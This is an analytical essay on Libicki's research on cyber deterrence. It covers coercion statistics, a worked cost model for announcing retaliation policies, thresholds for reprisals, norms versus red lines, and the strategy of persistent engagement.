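Painful cyberattacks have been rare, so leaders who want to dismiss the threat have few damaging examples to explain away. Researchers writing for the Cato Institute counted 272 major cyber operations between 2000 and 2016. Of these, 148 were espionage, 89 were disruption, and only 35 were meant to degrade the target's systems.

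Russia's war against Ukraine provided a larger test. Wilde, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, cites several studies finding that the overwhelming majority of Russian cyberattacks during the war hit civilian targets and government services. Ukraine did not give in, and the US Defense Department later attributed the attacks' limited results largely to the resilience of Ukrainian networks and to foreign help. This fits Libicki's point that the target's preparations can reduce the damage. But Russia was also bombing Ukraine, so the war cannot show what cyberattacks alone would have achieved.

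In *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, Lonergan and Poznansky (2023) object that skeptics hold cyberattacks to a standard that other weapons also fail to meet. German bombing did not break London, and the United States dropped millions of tons of ordnance in the Vietnam War and still lost. Sanctions on North Korea have achieved little. This is a fair challenge to Libicki's comparison with physical force, because predictable damage does not guarantee success. But Lonergan and Poznansky agree that cyberattack is "especially problematic", in part because its effects are usually mild and reversible. They add that a government may choose it to avoid a response that demands more sacrifice, and an opponent who realizes this will doubt the government's resolve.

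Libicki cites a 2017 article by Erica Lonergan (then writing as Borghard) and Shawn Lonergan among the works that find cyber coercion weak. Erica Lonergan and Montgomery (2022), in *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?*, draw on the same article for the point that threats of punishment lack credibility when cyber operations are nonviolent and do limited damage.

Demarest, Jost and Schub (2024), in *Bureaucracy and Cyber Coercion*, surveyed bureaucrats and then repeated the study with members of the public. The bureaucrats were more optimistic about every kind of coercion, which the researchers attributed to organizational culture rather than technical expertise. Officials who believe in coercion may overrate their own country's threats, but they may also take foreign threats more seriously. According to Columbia SIPA's *Professor Erica Lonergan Awarded the 2025 Amos Perlmutter Prize* (2026),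 Lonergan found that American practitioners tend to overestimate what adversaries can achieve through cyber coercion. If foreign officials make the same mistake about the United States, its cyber threats may deter more than Libicki expects.

### American policy since the article

The Department of Defense reached a similar conclusion to Libicki's from experience, writing in its *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) that cyber capabilities kept in reserve or used in isolation "render little deterrent effect on their own". A commentator in War on the Rocks called this the first time that a high-level American defense document had been so frank about the limits of cyber deterrence. The strategy does not independently confirm the academic research, though, because Lonergan was one of its lead writers.

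Libicki thinks a cyberattack adds little to the threat of a serious air campaign, whereas the department wrote that cyber capabilities combined with other instruments of national power create a deterrent "greater than the sum of its parts". Much of the difference arises because the department includes cyber operations that help conventional forces fight, which Libicki largely sets aside.

Britain reached a similar view. Stevens writes in *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'* that the force, which runs British offensive cyber operations, rejected deterrence by punishment. The government had admitted in its 2022 cyber strategy that its approach did not yet seem to have changed attackers' calculations much. General Magowan's November 2026 warning of consequences was therefore a marked change of tone.

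American policy has also become more assertive. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026) promised to use the full range of defensive and offensive cyber operations and "all instruments of national power" to increase the consequences for aggressors. Combining these tools is compatible with the department's 2023 judgment. But RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* describes the emphasis on disrupting adversaries before they act as a major departure from earlier strategies and an attempt to make up for the limits of cyber deterrence. The Politico report *Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026) found plenty of "braggadocio" in the text but little detail about how the administration would deter Russia and China.

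## Can reprisals deter cyberattacks, including constant minor intrusions?

Libicki recommends threatening cyberattacks only to deter other cyberattacks, where the punishment is easier to match to the offense. He adds that aggressors cannot be sure what they will gain from their own cyberattacks, so uncertainty weakens the temptation to attack as well as the threat of reprisal. This argument is more convincing for sabotage than for espionage, since a spy who has copied a database knows what it contains.

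Libicki sees many difficulties in deterrence within cyberspace, and he gave two of them his closest attention in other work. In 2009 he examined whether a government should announce that it will retaliate, and in 2017 he raised with Congress the question of which cyberattacks deserve a reprisal.

### Does it help to announce a policy of retaliation?

An explicit promise to retaliate makes the threat more credible, but it also makes failing to retaliate more embarrassing. Appendix B of the RAND study weighs these effects in a simple model.

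In the model, the victim of an attack identifies a prime suspect and then either retaliates against that state or does nothing. Libicki measures every outcome against the pain of the attack, which he sets at 1. Retaliating against the wrong state adds 5. Retaliating against the right one adds 0.5, because a longer conflict may follow, but only 0.3 if the victim had announced its policy and gains credit for keeping its word. Letting a guilty state go unpunished adds 1 for lost reputation, or 2 after an announcement.

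Suppose that a state was certainly responsible and that the prime suspect is 75 percent likely to be guilty. The costs, on top of the attack itself, are then:

| Response | Policy announced | Policy not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | (0.75 × 0.3) + (0.25 × 5) = 1.475 | (0.75 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 5) = 1.625 |
| Do nothing | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Announcing a policy of retaliation gives a government more reason to act on weak evidence, because it has promised to act. With Libicki's numbers, a government that has made no announcement does better to retaliate only if it is at least about 89 percent confident. An announcement lowers that threshold to about 64 percent.

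To compare the policies as a whole, Libicki assumes that the announcement reduces the chance of an attack from 85 to 80 percent. In this scenario, the prime suspect attacks less often, but other states and independent hackers attack slightly more often, some of them posing as the prime suspect. Attackers also hide their tracks better, so the target is less often sure who was responsible.

Total expected pain is 154.63 with an announcement, on a scale where one certain attack is 100. The study gives about 122 for the unannounced policy, but the rows of its table add up to 127.25. The announcement is worse by either figure. It removes 5 points by preventing attacks but adds about 32 through the target's responses, split almost evenly between lost reputation and reprisals against the wrong state.

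This result depends heavily on the assumption that an announcement doubles the cost of doing nothing. If that cost stayed at 1, the announced policy would total 118.75 and become the better choice. The two policies break even when doing nothing costs about 1.22 after an announcement. Libicki warns that invented numbers "prove nothing", though he thinks they show that the case for announcing is far from obvious.

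Waiting for better evidence can help. Suppose the target has announced its policy and is 60 percent sure of the prime suspect, and the only other possibility is independent hackers. The expected loss is 2.18 from retaliation and 1.2 from restraint, so the target should not retaliate. But suppose an investigation has a 25 percent chance of clearing the suspect and a 75 percent chance of raising the target's confidence to 80 percent. At 80 percent, the expected loss is 1.24 from retaliation and 1.6 from restraint, so the target should retaliate. Waiting for the investigation therefore lowers the target's expected loss from 1.2 to 0.93. However, a government that waits may look weak, and a late reprisal may look vindictive once the attack has left the news.

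The model allows at most one attack in each period and assumes that every attack does the same harm. It therefore leaves out the question of which attacks to punish, the subject of much of Libicki's March 2017 testimony to the House Armed Services Committee.

### What retaliation requires

Two years before Libicki testified, Admiral Michael Rogers, the head of US Cyber Command, told Congress that he needed more offensive capability to deter cyberattacks. Libicki replied that capability was only one of four prerequisites for deterrence, and the one least in doubt. The United States must also work out who attacked it, tell others which acts will bring reprisals, and persuade them that it will carry out its threats.

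Libicki acknowledged that attribution had improved considerably in ten years. The government had invested in intelligence and forensic methods, and in late 2012 the defense secretary claimed that investigators could trace two-thirds of incidents. Private security companies had also begun to publish their findings, which let the government make a case without revealing its sources.

Libicki doubted that the improvement in attribution would survive a serious policy of punishment. He told Congress that attribution would be "good until it becomes useful". Hackers who face few consequences have little reason to spend time and money hiding their origins, but they would take more care if they expected to be punished.

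The government also had trouble proving its case to others. After the attack on Sony, the FBI's public statement used only 140 words to explain why it blamed North Korea. Although an accused government already knows whether it is guilty, Libicki argued that convincing other countries matters because they may see an unexplained reprisal as aggression, and because an accused government that has credibly denied the charge can present its next attack as self-defense.

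Libicki thought the public American responses to the Sony and Democratic National Committee (DNC) attacks had been weak. Russia had to replace some expelled diplomats and faced additional sanctions, which it probably considered minor compared with the benefit of helping to defeat a candidate it disliked. Libicki allowed that restraint might have been wise. But he thought the United States would now have to respond seriously once before others might believe its threats, and several times before they probably would, and that each response would carry its own risks.

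### Where should the threshold be?

A reprisal against another state involves the president and can disturb the whole relationship between the two countries, so a government cannot order one for every network fault. Libicki considered several thresholds for reprisal and found problems with all of them.

| Proposed threshold | Problem |
|---|---|
| Any violation of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Other governments could enforce their own laws abroad in the same way, including laws against free speech. Hackers violate the act millions of times, and it covers espionage of the kind the United States conducts. |
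| The most serious 2 percent of cyberattacks | Cyberattacks have no minimum size, so nobody can count them all or identify the top 2 percent. |
| A set amount of economic damage | Many losses are hard to price. Sony's reported cost of $35 million left out much of the harm to reputations and the anxiety of its staff. |
| Harm to critical infrastructure | The government can extend the list after an attack, as it did when it added election systems after the DNC hack. |
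| Harm comparable to an armed attack under international law | The law concerns destruction and injury, so it may not cover a cyberattack that bankrupts a trading company. |

The United States had not consistently based its responses to cyberattacks on economic damage. Officials justified the response to the Sony attack as a defense of free speech. Iran's attack on the Las Vegas Sands casino company did roughly as much damage, yet the United States did not respond.

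The RAND study had considered loss of life as another threshold. Death is at least unambiguous, and few Americans thought the United States acted arbitrarily when it bombed Libya in 1986 after a bombing in Berlin killed two Americans. But cyberattacks kill only indirectly. The death during the Synnovis attack in London, for example, had several contributing causes, and it could be hard to base a reprisal on such a case.

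The study also suggested adding a wide margin for error to make an economic threshold more workable. A government could announce a limit of $1 million but retaliate only when the measured damage exceeded $10 million. This would reduce arguments about accounting, but attackers who noticed the margin would soon treat $10 million as the real limit.

### Why minor intrusions are the hardest case

In *Cyber Warfare in the 21st Century* (2017), the record of a House Armed Services Committee hearing, Jason Healey said that deterrence was working against cyberattacks that would cause death and destruction. He thought it was failing in the gray area between peace and war, where all the major cyber powers, including the United States, were attacking one another. He added that a state that believes it is striking back is harder to deter than one considering a first strike.

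Many intrusions in this gray area are too small to deserve a reprisal, but their benefits add up. In the earlier invented example, a thousand intrusions worth 0.01 each bring the intruder as much as one act worth 10. A reprisal that inflicts a loss of 15 would outweigh the gains from the whole campaign, but it would be absurdly harsh for any single intrusion. The victim may also discover only a few of the thousand.

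A government could punish every cyberattack, however minor. This would give it many chances to show its resolve before a major attack and stop opponents from testing how much they could get away with. But by the RAND study's calculations, the effort of organizing a reprisal could exceed the damage from a minor attack by several orders of magnitude. Minor attacks also leave less evidence, and the offender might mistake an equally small reprisal for an accident. If the offender did recognize the reprisal, it might learn to cover its tracks rather than stop.

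A high threshold avoids this work but implicitly permits every attack below it. In his testimony, Libicki suggested setting the threshold so low that the United States could tolerate any attack below it. He admitted this was "hardly a panacea". The government would have to answer every small attack above the threshold or lose credibility. And if small and large attacks brought the same response, an attacker who expected punishment anyway might as well do more damage.

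Espionage makes it harder to choose a threshold for reprisals because governments want to keep spying themselves. A threshold that covered all cyberespionage would condemn American operations against terrorists and hostile states. Enforcement would also be uneven, because a break-in can stay hidden for years, while disruption is usually obvious. According to the RAND study, punishing espionage might only lead spies to focus on valuable targets and work more discreetly.

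The victim also cannot always tell spying from preparation for an attack, because both begin with breaking in. Libicki suggested looking at what the intruder could hope to learn. The systems that control power stations or factories contain little information worth stealing but offer great opportunities for sabotage, so a government might reasonably treat intrusions there as a threat. American security agencies used similar reasoning in February 2024, when they warned that the Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon had broken into energy, water, transport and communications networks. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, partly because its targets did not fit ordinary espionage. Even when a government recognizes such a threat, it must still decide how to punish damage that has not yet happened.

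Libicki told the committee that a cyberattack that blacked out the country would clearly require a response, while other attacks were too trivial to answer. Until the government had a better basis for judging the cases in between, he said, it might have to limit reprisals to the obvious ones and use the rest to show what it would punish next time.

### Norms and red lines

Libicki thought the United States should develop its thresholds through norms, which also bind the state that invokes them, rather than through red lines, which a state sets for others and can ignore itself. Red lines have often been geographical. Under the Monroe Doctrine, for example, the United States opposed new European colonies in the Americas although colonization was accepted elsewhere. Cyberspace has no such boundaries, so a state finds it harder to justify a rule that applies only to others.

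The theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management shows the difference between a red line and a norm. The hack embarrassed Washington and gave China valuable information about federal employees. But James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. Washington could have declared another such theft a red line, and it might have been able to enforce it. But it could not have accused China of breaking a norm unless it was willing to give up such operations itself. Libicki thought the case would have been different if the records had reached the criminal market, because accepting espionage does not mean accepting every use of what spies take.

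Stealing trade secrets to benefit companies was easier for the United States to oppose, because it could plausibly say that it did not do this. In 2015 China agreed to stop, and the G20 group of major economies then adopted the same rule. The political scientist Martha Finnemore uses this case to show that a state cannot create a norm by announcing one. Despite American complaints, a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 members accepted it.

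In 2017 Libicki called the agreement a success and thought that China's respect for American attribution had probably helped. But Depp later wrote, in *In Cybserspace, Actions—Not Words—Define Norms*, that the ban on stealing intellectual property did not last as a working norm. The agreement shows that a government can be persuaded to accept a rule, but it is weak evidence that the government will keep following it.

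The DNC hack fell between the two cases. Stealing the emails was ordinary espionage, and Libicki thought the United States would not have responded if Russia had kept them to itself. It responded because Russia published them to influence an election, but no one had warned Russia that doing so would bring a reprisal. American conduct would also have violated a general ban on influencing foreign elections, so Libicki proposed a narrower norm against stealing information through hacking and publishing it for political ends.

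Norms still need enforcement. A state that sets a red line has to enforce it alone. A norm makes enforcement a shared duty, which can bring allies together but also lets each of them leave the work to others. Libicki noted that the United States had responded to the attack on Sony but not to a longer and more damaging series of attacks on its ally South Korea. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, added that norms are less effective when they conflict with a country's core interests. This seriously limits rules about espionage, which most governments consider essential to their security.

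In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Joseph Nye also included norms among the ways states discourage hostile acts, along with punishment, defense and entanglement. Entanglement means that states hold back from attacks that would also hurt themselves. Good defenses are especially useful against minor intrusions because they don't require a threshold for reprisals or proof of who was responsible. Libicki had similarly concluded in 2009 that in cyberspace the best defense was usually "a good defense".

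### Constant contest in place of threats

The political scientists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett want states to stop relying on threats to deter minor intrusions. In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (2018), they argue that strategy must follow from the structure of cyberspace. Networks connect rivals all the time, so a state cannot wait for an attack and then decide whether to punish it. Under their strategy of persistent engagement, a state continuously exposes intruders, disrupts their work and closes the weaknesses they exploit. An article in War on the Rocks describes the resulting contest as a cycle in which one state takes a limited gain, such as an aircraft design, and the other repairs its defenses and looks for gains of its own. Over time the rivals may reach an unspoken understanding of what is acceptable.

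This approach avoids several of Libicki's problems. An operator who shuts down a hostile server does not need to prove in public who owned it or show that the damage crossed a threshold. The operation can succeed by making the next intrusion harder, even if the intruder is not afraid. A paper from IDA, a nonprofit institute that does research for the Pentagon, proposes using continuous action against campaigns short of armed conflict and reserving deterrence for crises and war. This division largely matches Healey's account of where deterrence works.

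The United States adopted much of this thinking. Cyber Command called for "persistent action" in April 2018, according to the Cato Institute, and Miller and Pollard's *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019) describes persistent engagement as a central part of the command's strategy.

The hope for unspoken rules is the weakest part of the argument. The Atlantic Council's *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy* (2022) warns that the American strategy may give rivals little reason to avoid accidents and reckless behavior, and calls for explicit bargaining as well. Depp quotes Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis, who describe two decades of growing aggression as "like a ratchet, not a pendulum". Depp also reports that Libicki uses "normalization" to mean that a practice becomes acceptable through repetition, without any agreement. Constant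 engagement could produce restraint in this way, but it could equally make constant attacks seem normal.

Others think the United States can still improve its threats. *Transparent Cyber Deterrence* (Tate, 2022) argues that the country should reveal more of its offensive capabilities, but this would mainly strengthen the prerequisite that Libicki considers least in doubt. The Stimson Center (2025) addresses the other prerequisites more directly. It wants states to publish their views on what counts as a use of force or an armed attack in cyberspace, and to answer hostile acts with lawful measures such as sanctions, indictments and diplomacy. Clearer legal thresholds would help deter major attacks, but most intrusions would remain below them.

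Soesanto's more basic objection is that scholars have applied theories of deterrence from the physical world to cyberspace, where they may not fit. Libicki had opened the RAND study with much the same warning, that rules learned in other kinds of warfare do not translate reliably to cyberspace.

### Something to give up

Libicki had become more pessimistic about punishment by the time he wrote *Obnoxious Deterrence* (2022). He called the results of American penalties disappointing and saw little evidence that they had permanently reduced hostile activity. The United States had also cast itself as a judge, which left it with the burden of proof. Other countries rejected it as a judge but took advantage of that burden.

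Libicki examined an alternative in which the United States would begin its own malicious cyber activity to trade it away. In the OPM case, Washington had no norm to invoke because it did not want to give up similar espionage. With a new and irritating activity to abandon, it could offer an agreement that restrained both sides. He expected such an agreement to be easier to enforce than a one-sided red line like President Biden's demand that Russia stop condoning its citizens' attacks on American critical infrastructure.

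The United States would need to find an activity that annoys the other side enough to make it negotiate, but that Washington values so little that it would be willing to stop. Libicki concluded that few activities may meet both conditions. Even if the two governments reached an agreement, many of the old problems would return as soon as one accused the other of breaking it.
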